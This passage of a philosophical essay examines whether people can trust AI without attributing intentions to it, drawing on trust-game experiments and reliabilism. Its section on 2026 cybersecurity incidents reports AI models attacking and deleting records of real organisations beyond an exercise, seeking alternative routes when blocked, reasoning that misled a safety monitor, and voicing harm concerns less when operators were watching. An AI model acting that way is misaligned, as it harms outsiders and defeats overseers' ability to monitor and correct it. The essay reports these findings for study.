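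Hatherley treats trust between people as the standard example of trust and asks how closely other cases resemble it. He compares this method to a study by Coleman and Kay, who found that people decide whether something is a lie by how closely it resembles typical lies. In his view, trust in medical AI resembles trust between people too little to count. But because resemblance comes in degrees, his method leaves some room for that conclusion to change. Trust in a system that detected when its instructions did not suit a particular patient, and alerted someone, would come closer to the standard example than trust in a program that only labels scans.

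### Chen's proposal for machines that respond to trust

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, attributes more to the machine. He distinguishes original intentionality from derived intentionality. A thought about milk is about milk without anyone having to interpret it, whereas the word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way. John Searle tied original intentionality to the biochemistry of brains, which would leave computers with the derived kind at most. Chen disagrees and, following Terrell Bynum, suggests that a computer with sensors and the right history could have rudimentary intentional states of its own, because its states would be about things in the world.

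Even if Chen is right, such states would not amount to aims. A smoke alarm has an internal state that is about smoke, but it does not want people to leave the house.

Chen also argues that as people become more vulnerable to AI, it becomes less plausible to say they merely rely on it. He accepts that vulnerability alone is not enough, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. He thinks that if AI systems also have intentional states, people are more likely to feel betrayed when the systems fail. This may be true, but the betrayal test concerns whether feeling betrayed is appropriate, not whether it is likely.

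Chen's practical proposal concerns trust-responsiveness, the kind of response to being trusted that Pepijn Al finds missing in cars and recommendation systems. Philip Pettit argued that people often respond to trust because they want others to think well of them. Chen suggests giving a similar incentive to AI systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In his example, lenders and other interested parties would rate a credit-scoring system's decisions, much as guests rate hotels, and the ratings would become part of its reward. Alternatively, the system could infer a suitable reward by observing a trustworthy scorer that is not an AI.

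This would probably not make a system responsive to trust in Chen's own sense. He says that such responsiveness requires conscious awareness that somebody is counting on you. A reward for good ratings produces only a tendency to do whatever gets good ratings, which could mean pleasing the raters at other people's expense. Chen's examples of raters include lenders, financial institutions, economists and government agencies, but not borrowers, who may have the most to lose from a bad decision. He acknowledges that a system may exploit a badly specified reward, but considers this a general problem for AI research and no reason to dismiss the proposal.

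Chen also offers a more cautious version of his view, in which people trust an "AI ecosystem" of companies, researchers and users instead of the system itself. This is close to Sutrop's position that trust in AI is trust in the people behind it.

### Four commitments

Starke et al. and Chen use words like "intention" for several different things. Suppose a hospital uses a software agent to book follow-up scans. The manager could make stronger or weaker claims about what the agent is.

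| Commitment | What the manager might say | Can an account of trust without intentions accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from statistics | "It booked 97 of the last 100 patients within a week." | Yes |
| Using the intentional stance as a device | "It wants the earliest slot, so if our scanner is full it will try the other clinic." | Yes, as a way of predicting |
| Holding that the system really has aims | "It really is trying to get patients seen quickly." | It can leave the question open |
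| Holding the system morally responsible | "It owed her an earlier slot, and it has wronged her." | No |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. He called the third the intentional stance. Almost nobody could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by asking what an opponent who wanted to win would play.

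The second commitment does not entail the third, because people can use the stance without believing that the system has any aims. A driver whose satnav is out of date may say that it thinks the bypass doesn't exist, and correctly predict that it will send her through the town centre. If a philosopher convinced her that satnavs have no thoughts, she would make the same prediction.

Dennett would have objected to making too wide a gap between treating a system as having beliefs and its actually having them. He held that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably across a wide range of situations, and that there is nothing more to having them. But even on his view, somebody's use of the stance does not show that it works that well. The manager's remark about the earliest slot would not prove that the booking agent wants anything, especially if the remark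 helped her predict only one kind of behaviour.

In his master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) applies a similar device to AI as a source of information. He proposes modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, people who pass on knowledge by telling others things. This would let philosophers use what they already know about choosing between experts without granting that AI has mental states. As with other models, the conclusions carry over only where the similarities are relevant. A physician could ask about an AI system's past accuracy, as she would about a consultant's, but she should not assume that embarrassment would keep the system from inventing a reference.

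Bell presumes that current AI systems have no mental states, though he admits this is not certain. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an aim because of the job it does, not what it is made of, and their view may allow AI systems to have beliefs and aims. Bell says if this turned out to be right, philosophers could describe such systems literally and give up the model.

The third commitment does not entail the fourth. The two-year-old pulls the cup off the table deliberately but cannot answer for doing so. An AI system could have aims as real as the child's and still be unable to answer for what it did.

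An account of trust that does not rely on intentions can therefore use the first two commitments. It can also leave the third open, as long as trust does not depend on the answer. A rider may be sure that her horse wants to get home, but trust it on a busy road because it has stayed calm in traffic for years. The account cannot use the fourth commitment, because blaming a system for wronging someone treats it as having acted on intentions for which it must answer. The account has to find people to hold responsible instead.

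### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Booking scans is an easy case for these distinctions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a harder one. The company's Claude models had been doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, models gained access to real organisations' systems.

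In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their own statements. It now judged that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased. It also found that they had not tried to conceal evidence of what they did and had no goals beyond the task.

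These findings cover only the four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) examines a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Calling someone reckless, or saying that they tried to conceal something, normally attributes a state of mind to them. If an account of trust doesn't need intentions, we should be able to report what Anthropic found in September without such words.

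### Restating "reckless"

One might first say that the models kept trying to solve the exercise, even in ways that harmed outsiders, after receiving strong evidence that the outsiders were real.

In the company's experiments, researchers reran Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from a point just before it committed to its main plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. It stopped pursuing the plan by its original route only when the researchers inserted a plain statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

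In some ways this is more useful than the word "reckless", which also covers a model that behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Someone deciding how to supervise the two models would want to know about this difference.

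However, a list of rates is little help in predicting what will happen in a new situation. After the plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route, the model searched in 22 per cent of runs for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. A third, internal research model left its targets alone when researchers showed it only unmistakable evidence that they were real, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Knowing only how often the models used the first route gives no reason to expect these searches, but anyone who thinks of the models as trying to finish the exercise will expect them to look for another way when one is blocked. This is a good argument for using the intentional stance as a device, and a supporter of an intention-free account can accept it.

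The stance does not fit everything the models did. Researchers also inserted a reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. This is hard to explain by the model's aims, because a person determined to finish would not usually give up so easily, and one who had accepted the limit would not forget it three steps later. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity can override an instruction. That explanation does not depend on aims. The result is also discouraging for anyone hoping for trust-responsive machines, because we would not leave a colleague to do a job alone if he needed the same reminder every few minutes.

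The finding of biased reasoning raises a similar difficulty. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly identified only 1 per cent as real in its reasoning. One can report this without mentioning motives by saying that the model classified the same evidence differently depending on what came before it. But that leaves out the suspicion that it was rationalizing its way to the conclusion that allowed it to continue.

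Anthropic looked for signs of this with tools that turn the model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tools' output indicated that the environment was real. The company considers this weak evidence, partly because such tools can produce false descriptions. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief.

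### Restating "no attempt at concealment"

Anthropic found no attempt to hide the models' actions, but this finding is harder to restate without referring to intentions. Saying that the models did nothing that made their actions harder to detect would be false, because in the Mythos 5 incident the model's written reasoning had that effect. When Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the incident, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. The reasoning had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

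Describing only effects creates the opposite problem, because it loses a distinction that overseers need. In one incident, a model deleted records belonging to a real company. Deleting records can be a way of hiding what one has done or it can be ordinary damage, depending on its purpose. The word "attempt" marks the difference between hiding something and merely making it hard to see. If a model's reasoning happens to mislead a monitor, removing the reasoning may fix the problem, but a model that is hiding what it does may find another way to avoid the improved monitor.

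Much of the distinction can be recovered by asking how a model would behave if conditions changed, for instance if nobody were watching. In one such experiment by Anthropic, researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to ask about possible harm. The model acknowledged some in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic says the effect is not large, but takes it to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people.

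That is slightly at odds with the finding that there was no concealment, although that finding was about evidence of the model's actions, not about its doubts. Someone giving an intention-free account can report both percentages and advise overseers not to rely on the model's statements about harm, without deciding whether the model had any doubts to suppress. Researchers would need many more such comparisons to say how the model would behave under a new monitor, and test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

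The restatements leave out blame entirely. Calling a person reckless partly means reproaching her for taking a risk with other people. Anthropic's experiments do not require anyone to reproach a model, and there are people who can answer for what happened whether or not the model had aims. An outside partner built the exercises that had the configuration error. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now thinks that leaving the training out was a mistake.

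## Whether people can expect without imagining a mind

Describing what a machine did without mentioning its intentions takes effort, and a busy physician may not make that effort. If people always imagine a mind behind the machines they depend on, an account of expectations that don't involve imagining a mind applies to no one. Psychologists have tested this by asking people what mental states they attribute to an AI system, then checking whether the answers predict how far they follow its advice. Economists have had people risk money on machines and on other people, then compared how much they risked and how they felt afterwards.

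### Intelligence, experience and advice

Older experiments suggested that imagining a mind makes people trust a machine more. People trusted a driverless car more if it had a name, a gender and a voice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) point out in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that such cues could affect trust in several ways. A voice might make a car seem more intelligent or more capable of feeling. The older experiments could not show which impression mattered, so Colombatto and colleagues measured each one separately.

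In the summer of 2024, the study's 410 participants, all in the United States, answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the participants were. Before or after the quiz, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for twenty other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as knowing and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness.

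On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and 43 per cent gave it the lowest possible score for consciousness. When its choice conflicted with theirs, they switched to its choice 58 per cent of the time. Those who rated its intelligence higher switched more often, and those who rated its experience higher switched somewhat less often. Consciousness ratings had little relation to switching (correlation −0.10), and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation.

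People evidently do not have to imagine that a system feels anything before they follow its advice. It is harder to say whether they imagined no mind at all, since knowing and deciding are mental states too. Someone who gives ChatGPT 90 for memory may mean only that it stores a lot of information, as a laptop does. If most participants understood the terms this way, the intelligence rating was close to a rating of competence, and it is unsurprising that people take more advice from a source they consider competent. None of the items covered wanting or intending, so the study does not show whether those who took the advice thought that ChatGPT meant well or owed them a right answer.

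The result may also be specific to quizzes. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion could matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health.

Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of its advice. A researcher who had only surveyed them would have concluded that belief in machine consciousness increases trust.

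Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar division between thinking and feeling among 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below everything except robots for experience. Their ratings did not depend on whether they had read a news story that described ChatGPT in human or computational terms. But in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and the companion video did change the capacities people attributed to the models. Perhaps it had more effect because it suggested what kind of relationship to have with a system, while the metaphor in the news story only described the system.

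### Predicting a machine from goals it does not have

People can also use Dennett's intentional stance while denying that the system has any real goals. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023) gives direct evidence of this. Its participants believed that bots behave as if they wanted to earn money, collect likes on social media or avoid bans from online communities because somebody had programmed them that way, but not that bots feel a need for these things. An account of trust without intentions needs this distinction, though the participants made it in answer to a question that drew their attention to it.

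A later experiment, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, observed people's behavior instead of asking them questions. Participants played for money in a game where each player picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average. If all the players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they all pick zero. The same people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against humans, mainly because more of them picked zero. They seem to have expected the models to reason well. Chess players expect the same of a chess program, so this is not evidence that the participants believed the models were conscious or had a sense of duty.

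### Money entrusted to people and robots

Economists usually measure trust with an investment game. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) ran it with 387 people, most of them undergraduates, in *Trust in Humans and Robots*. An investor received $10 and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee then chose how much to return. Of the investors, 85 played with another person, 71 with a robot, and 73 with a robot whose earnings went to another participant. The "robot" was a program that picked at random from the sums people had returned after receiving the same amount.

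Investors sent an average of $6.01 to a person, $6.11 to the robot playing on its own and $6.18 to the robot playing on someone's behalf. Afterwards, everyone rated their emotions on a five-point scale. The table shows how strongly investors' emotions were related to what had happened, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation).

| Investor's feeling | Person | Robot alone | Robot playing for a person |
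|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration at earning less | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Anger at losing more of the money sent | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Gratitude for a larger return | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Guilt about having sent less | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Schniter and colleagues' participants took the same risk with a robot as with a person, but their anger and gratitude followed the outcome significantly more closely when the trustee was a person. Guilt depended on whether a person stood to gain from the investment, and the differences in frustration were not statistically significant. Schniter and colleagues treat frustration as a response to missing a goal, and anger as a response to someone who places too little value on your welfare. This is close to the philosophers' distinction between disappointment and betrayal.

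The robot did make people angry, though. Anger averaged 1.80 among those who played with the robot alone and 1.72 among those who played with a person, but the two groups differed in how steeply anger rose with the loss. A rating of the single word "angry" can't distinguish between different reactions to the robot. Some investors may have thought it ought to have returned more, while others may have been annoyed at losing, as people are with a vending machine that keeps their coin.

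The equal investments also show less than they appear to, because the robot copied people's choices and the investors knew it. An investor who expected a fair return from the robot was therefore predicting what people would do. The experiment shows that people will accept similar odds from a machine, but it does not show that they would rely equally on a machine with its own way of behaving.

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, also compared a human trustee with a machine that returned money with the same probability as people. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers controlled for what participants believed the trustee would do and for their attitudes to unknown odds. Software that reads facial expressions also registered more anger towards human trustees while participants were still deciding.

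One explanation is betrayal aversion, meaning that people would rather lose money to chance than lose the same sum to someone who chose to let them down. If this is right, the physician might hesitate longer before relying on a radiologist than on a program with the same error rate, because only the radiologist could betray her. This fits poorly with Gambetta's definition of trust as a level of subjective probability, which implies that equal confidence means equal trust. A supporter of the definition could reply that the participants trusted both equally but wanted better odds before risking a betrayal.

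### What people think they owe a machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) separates expectation from obligation in the other direction, by examining how people treat a machine that has trusted them. The researchers compared 600 people who took part in Japan in 2021 with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. In their version of the game, the first player could end it with 30 points each or take a chance on the second player, who could then either share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

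As first players, 78 per cent of Americans took a chance on an AI agent and 74 per cent on a person. As second players, 75 per cent shared with a person who had taken a chance on them, but only 34 per cent shared with an AI agent that had. In Japan, 66 per cent shared with a person and 56 per cent with an AI agent. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited an AI agent in this game or a similar one rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for exploiting a person. Japanese participants rated their guilt about exploiting an AI agent at 2.5.

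The Americans readily expected cooperation from an AI agent to which they felt they owed very little. Exploiting it also harmed no other person, because nobody received its points. The Japanese results suggest that this separation between expectation and obligation varies from place to place, although the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap the size of the one it observed in Japan. Karpus and colleagues cite evidence that people in Japan are more inclined to think robots can have emotions, but they treat this explanation for the difference as speculative.

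Guilt about exploiting a machine is poor evidence of whether people trust it in the full sense. Someone may feel that she owes a horse decent treatment without thinking that it owes her anything. To find out whether people have normative expectations of a machine, researchers would need to ask them what they think it ought to do for them.

### When players have to guess what the machine will do

In some newer games, people entrust less to machines than to other people. In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other participant. In the trust game, 74 per cent trusted a partner who decided personally, but 62 per cent did when ChatGPT would decide. When players could not tell whether the partner or ChatGPT would decide,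 they behaved much as they did with people. Letting the partner adjust ChatGPT to his own preferences did not make up for what players lost by trusting less.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, gave 400 people in the United States a short description of the other player before a single round. The player was described as a human or an AI agent, with skills of 1 or 10 out of 10, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who wants what is best for itself. The described intentions made a bigger difference for AI agents than for humans, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected good intentions to matter more for humans and skill to matter more for AI agents. Participants sent the well-meaning AI agent as much as the well-meaning human, but sent the selfish AI agent much less than the selfish human.

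| Study | What players knew about the machine | Trust in a person | Trust in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schniter and colleagues, robot alone | It copied sums that people had returned | $6.01 of $10 | $6.11 of $10 |
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | Its developers meant it to be sensitive to outcomes as people are | 74% took the risk | 78% took the risk |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | The same | 68% took the risk | 79% took the risk |
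| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT was deciding for another participant | 74% took the risk | 62% took the risk |
| Samson and Zaleskiewicz, "partner" | It wanted what was best for the player | 6.31 of 10 tokens | 6.32 of 10 tokens |
| Samson and Zaleskiewicz, "opponent" | It wanted what was best for itself | 4.85 of 10 tokens | 3.47 of 10 tokens |

In the studies in the table, when researchers told players that the machine behaved like people, or was meant to, players trusted it about as much as they trusted people. Players in the ChatGPT experiment had to guess how the AI would behave, and they rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. They could therefore have trusted it less because they expected it to behave differently, without having any special moral attitude to machines.

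In Samson and Zaleskiewicz's study, one short description of what an AI agent wanted changed the average investment by almost three tokens. This need not mean that participants were unable to leave intentions out, because in this game what the other player wants is also the best available clue to how much it will send back. A participant who was sure that software wants nothing could take the sentence as a description of the agent's programming and send the same amount. The description of skill was much less informative, because a skilful player of this game might keep everything. The participants also had little at stake, as each token was worth a penny.

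### Performance trust and moral trust

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about predictions and moral expectations separately. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed one in which respondents rate how well each word in a list describes a robot. Words such as "reliable" and "capable" measure what they call performance trust, and words such as "sincere" and "ethical" measure moral trust. Respondents can also say that a word does not fit. This option matters for the philosophical dispute because it distinguishes people who think a robot is insincere from people who think it could be neither sincere nor insincere. On an ordinary scale, both groups would give the robot a low score.

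A high moral score would not necessarily mean that the physician thinks a scan-reading program has a conscience. She might call it "ethical" because it works equally well on all her patients, or because its makers protect patients' privacy.

Few studies of trust in AI divide the subject so carefully. In 2021, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux reviewed experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that many didn't define trust, that measures differed between experiments, and that researchers often equated following a system's advice with trusting it. In 2024, Benk and colleagues surveyed 1,156 empirical articles and criticized the field for having too few theoretical models suited to particular contexts and relying heavily on exploratory methods.

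The trust games have the same problem. Samson and Zaleskiewicz asked participants how "trustworthy" the other player was, then averaged the answer with a friendliness rating to check whether their description had conveyed warmth. Another researcher could have reported the same answer as a measure of trust. In the quiz about populations, trust meant changing an answer, and in the investment game it meant sending money. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "trust in AI" even if their measurements don't conflict.

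*When Trust Collides* (2025) illustrates why studies should ask about performance and morality separately instead of using a single score for trust. Participants compared an opponent based on a language model with one that followed fixed rules, in a game where each player can gain by betraying the other. When asked about being betrayed, 83.3 per cent morally condemned the language model more, partly because its betrayal seemed more deliberate. But 60 per cent considered the rule-based opponent's results more reliable. The sample may have been small, since all the reported percentages are consistent with a group of thirty people.

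### Quasi-others and quasi-trust

The philosopher Don Ihde used the term "quasi-other" for a machine that people treat as something between a thing and a person, with an otherness "stronger than mere objectness" but weaker than that of an animal or a human. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots. A chatbot says "I", answers follow-up questions and may pause before replying, and the pause can feel like thinking. Heersmink and colleagues maintain that current models have no minds, but that it is hard not to attribute human qualities to them to some extent. Bareis makes the quasi-other one of four dimensions of trustworthy AI, and points out that people never see a system's code or databases in daily use.

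According to *The Embodied Hijack* (2026), a systematic review found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge do not have them, especially systems that produce language and respond to what the user says. Some of this is probably just the intentional stance, in which people predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. However, *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) warns that a significant number of users may mean these attributions literally, citing incidents in which people took extreme actions after becoming closely attached to a language model.

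Mark Coeckelbergh, who later worked on the European Commission's guidelines as an expert, used the idea of the quasi-other in a 2012 article, *Can we trust robots?* He objected to theories in which separate individuals assess each other before deciding whether to trust. In his view, people already live in relationships of trust and mostly notice them when something goes wrong. A robot that appears to speak and act for itself can become part of such relationships, and people may then have "quasi-trust" in it, even though it is not a person. He advised designers to match robots' appearance to what people can properly expect of them, and said judgements about trust in robots must take account of cultural differences. The results from Japan and the United States partly support his point about culture.

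Quasi-trust is a useful name for an attitude that is warmer than reliance but does not involve a firm belief in a mind. The name describes the attitude but does not justify it. If a robot's appearance is enough to produce quasi-trust, a swindler's robot can produce it as easily as an honest manufacturer's. A user's feeling of betrayal, or lack of anger, also does not show whether the robot owed her anything.

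Heersmink and colleagues also claim that the more people attribute human qualities to language models, the more they tend to trust their responses. The quiz about populations supports this only for the trust people reported. People who believed ChatGPT was intelligent tended to take more of its advice, but those who believed it had feelings did not. Treating a chatbot as company may be largely separate from believing its answers about populations.

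In the best-known story about quasi-others, from the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, even though she had watched him work on it for months. *I know very well, but all the same…* (4TU.Ethics, November 2026) uses the story to argue that teaching people how chatbots work will not protect them from harmful attachments, because the cause is often what they want rather than what they know. That may be true of attachment, but the story is weaker evidence that she imagined a mind in the program, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

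## How far a record of reliable behaviour justifies an expectation

A physician who doesn't attribute a mind to a scan-reading program still needs a reason to expect its next reading to be right, and the obvious reason is that its earlier readings were right. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reasons this way about AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. But a wrong protein shape may only waste a month of a biologist's work, while a missed tumour can kill someone, so the physician needs to know more precisely what a good record proves.

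### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's outputs because the system is reliable, without looking inside it. Durán and Formanek developed it for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma discussed it for medical AI in 2021. It adapts an older theory of knowledge, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but when they see a cup on the table, they are justified in believing it is there, because eyesight in good light is usually accurate.

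In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) says that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Durán treats reliability as a tendency, which covers what the algorithm would do in cases it has not yet been run on. A good record is therefore only evidence of reliability, since an algorithm can have one by luck.

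People have to infer this tendency from what Durán calls reliability indicators. He compares them to the reasons for relying on a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics to build it, researchers know what they are looking at, and other scientists can reject what they report. His earlier work focused on technical performance, but he now distinguishes three kinds of indicator. The illustrative questions in the last column are not his.

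| Kind of indicator | What it covers | What a hospital might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, validation, data quality, behaviour on unfamiliar data | How many tumours did the program miss at hospitals that supplied none of its training data? |
| Scientific practice | How well the system incorporates scientific concepts and expert knowledge | Did radiologists decide which training images showed tumours? |
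| Acceptance by expert communities | Debate, testing and replication by people who could reject the system | Has anyone outside the company repeated its results? |

Durán uses a notorious 2016 study to show why good scores are not enough to justify believing a program's results. Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored about 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, as expected if the original labels had contained a real pattern. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that have nothing to do with the distance between a person's eyes.

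The example is a problem for Durán's definition, because if the network would classify most new faces correctly, it produces true outputs most of the time, and its outputs justify belief after all. Durán would do better to answer that it probably would not, and he does doubt that its accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs. On this reading, scientific practice matters because it helps people judge whether a record will continue. If nobody can think of a good reason why a method should work, its success so far may be due to something peculiar about the test.

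An algorithm can also be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán credits IBM's Watson for Oncology with success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnoses. This disagreement shows that a hospital in Seoul could not simply adopt a New York hospital's expectations of the program, though it does not prove that the program was wrong.

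Durán and Pozzi illustrate the third kind of indicator with a BenevolentAI system that picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it to those patients. The debate was useful because it showed which patients the recommendation did not suit. Acceptance without such debate would be weak evidence of reliability, since a whole profession can be mistaken. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes this kind of indicator more carefully, as practices that make reliability "contestable, auditable, and corrigible over time".

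### Rare failures and missing indicators

Durán and Pozzi object to computational reliabilism using the case of a program whose diagnoses generally agree with those of human oncologists, but which classifies one patient with cancer as healthy. The program still counts as reliable because it is right most of the time. They ask whether physicians are entitled to keep relying on it, and leave the question open.

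Being right "most of the time" is too low a standard for medicine, because a program that is right in 51 per cent of cases meets it, as does one that errs once in 8,000. Physicians need an error rate that they can compare with the harm an error does, and they need to know what kind of error occurred. If the program missed a faint tumour that most radiologists would have missed, its error rate may be all that matters, but if it missed an obvious one, it may have a fault that will affect the next similar patient too. The hospital then has good reason to stop using the program until somebody finds out whether it has such a fault, even though one more error barely changes the average.

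Unlike a record of outcomes, other indicators can warn people of a problem before the first failure. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were often cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. A hospital that knew this would have had reason to distrust the machine even if every treatment so far had been correct.

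The second objection is that people seldom have all the relevant indicators, so they rely too heavily on the few they do have. Durán and Pozzi call this the "tyranny of the few". A vendor might give a hospital a high accuracy figure but no information about where the test images came from. Durán and Pozzi recommend gathering as many different indicators as possible, and see it as an advantage that these come from independent sources. But that advantage disappears if the vendor supplies all of them. They also admit that nobody knows how many indicators would be enough, and Durán offers no rule for what to do when indicators conflict.

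### What a clean record proves

Suppose the scan-reading program has read n scans without an error. If its true error rate is p, and the readings are independent of each other, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate by asking how high p could be before this chance fell to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

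p ≈ 3/n.

The true rate could be higher than this, but a program with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 33 cases |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 333 cases |
| 8,000 | 0.0375% | 2,700 cases |
| 24,000 | 0.0125% | 8,000 cases |

In the earlier calculation about checking, where an error did harm equivalent to 50,000 minutes of work, a five-minute check was worthwhile unless the error rate was below 0.000125, or one in 8,000. A hospital that wanted to drop the check based on the record alone would therefore need about 24,000 cases without an error. Eight thousand would be too few, because a program that errs on average once in 8,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of getting through that many without an error. If the program made one error during the test,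 the hospital would need about 38,000 cases to support the same limit on the error rate.

The bound depends on which cases the hospital counts. Suppose one scan in 100 shows a tumour, and the only error that matters is missing one. The 24,000 scans then include about 240 tumours. If the program found them all, the hospital can say that the program misses a tumour in fewer than one in 8,000 scans, but only that it misses fewer than one in 80 *tumours*, because 3/240 is 0.0125. Both statements are correct, but the second is the relevant one for a patient who has a tumour.

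The hospital also has to find out whether each reading was right. A missed tumour may not cause symptoms for months, and the patient may have moved to another city by then. A record can look clean because nobody followed up the patients.

Even a properly checked record supports the bound only if the cases are independent and the conditions stay the same. Independence can fail badly for software. If the program has learned to look for one hospital's scanner mark, 24,000 scans from there show almost nothing about how it will perform elsewhere. The bound may also no longer hold if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat younger patients.

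The system must not change either. At 100 scans a day, collecting 24,000 cases takes eight months, and a vendor who updates the program every three months would keep making the record out of date. The vendor could test each new version on the old scans in much less time, but this test loses much of its value if the developers have used the same scans to improve the program.

### How an average hides risk

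A record with some errors in it usually reaches the physician as an average. Suppose 95 per cent of scans are ordinary and the program gets 1 per cent of them wrong, while the other 5 per cent are blurred and it gets 20 per cent of those wrong. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195,

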